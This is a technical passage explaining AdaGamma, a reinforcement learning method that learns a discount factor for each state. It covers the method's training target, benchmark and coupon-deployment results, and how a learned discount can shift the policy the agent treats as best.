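In all these papers, the discount defines what the agent should achieve, but it can also serve as a tool for learning. Many researchers train an agent with a discount of 0.99 but judge it by its total reward. The discount limits how far errors in the value estimates can spread, but introduces some bias. The best balance between these effects may differ between states, so *AdaGamma* trains a small neural network to choose a discount for each state while the agent learns.

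Sutton and Barto describe a varying discount as a change to the problem and a varying $\lambda$ as a change to the solution method. *AdaGamma*, however, uses the discount for a purpose closer to that of $\lambda$.

#### How the network learns a discount

If the network is trained to minimize the squared error between the current estimate and the target $r + \gamma(s)\,V(s')$, it can reduce the error by lowering $\gamma(s)$, which makes the target depend less on the next estimate. In a test on a navigation task, the discounts collapsed to about 0.911 in nearly every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

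*AdaGamma* instead compares the one-step target with a return $G$ over five real steps, which uses a separate reference discount. The network adjusts $\gamma(s)$ to bring the two closer together. For a single transition, the best value is

$$\gamma(s) = \frac{G - r}{V(s')}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 and the next state's estimated value is 50. If the five-step return is 50, the best discount is 0.98. If the return is 46, the estimate was probably too high, and the best discount is 0.90. In the navigation test, this method gave an average discount of 0.971 with a standard deviation of 0.022.

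If the value estimates were exactly right for the reference discount, $G$ would on average equal $r$ plus the reference discount times $V(s')$, and the network would learn the same discount in every state. The learned discounts therefore differ between states largely because the estimates and data are imperfect. These differences may change as the agent improves, whereas a discount that defines a task should stay the same.

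#### Results

The table compares three ways to choose the discount in soft actor–critic, a widely used deep learning algorithm. The "uncertainty rule" adjusts a single discount that applies to all states. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Fixed at 0.99 | Uncertainty rule | Learned for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, reward | 27.8 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| Navigation, safety cost | 52.5 | 37.5 | 29.4 |
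| Humanoid robot, reward | 5,371 | 6,606 | 6,908 |
| Four-legged robot, reward | 3,101 | 3,621 | 4,130 |

The learned discount had the best average on every measure, but the uncertainty rule achieved about 80% of the improvement on the humanoid and half of it on the four-legged robot. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving away from 0.99. To check this, *AdaGamma* also tested fixed discounts equal to the learned averages, which performed worse than the learned function. Results for the four-legged robot varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 748 for the fixed discount and 1,155 for the learned one. A second algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also improved, from 412 to 477 on the humanoid.

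JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, also tested the method outside simulation, using it for four weeks to choose which coupons to offer. Of about a million users, half received coupons chosen with the learned discount function and half received coupons chosen with ordinary soft actor–critic. Orders per user increased more with the learned discount function, while the overall subsidy was almost the same for both groups.

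#### When tuning changes the goal

A learned discount still affects which policy the agent considers best. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for 1.05. If the network sets the discount in this state to 0.9, waiting is worth 0.945, so the agent takes the immediate reward. At 0.999, waiting is worth about 1.049, so the agent waits and gets the higher total reward. The proofs in *AdaGamma* guarantee the best policy only for a fixed discount function, and that policy may differ from the one with the highest total reward.

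The benchmarks measure reward directly, so mistakes of this kind lower the agent's score, but the learned discount still improved the scores. Tuning the discount would be riskier in White's taxi task, where the discount of 0 or 0.1 at the pickup is part of the designer's specification. A network restricted to discounts between 0.9 and 0.999 would remove the pickup subgoal.
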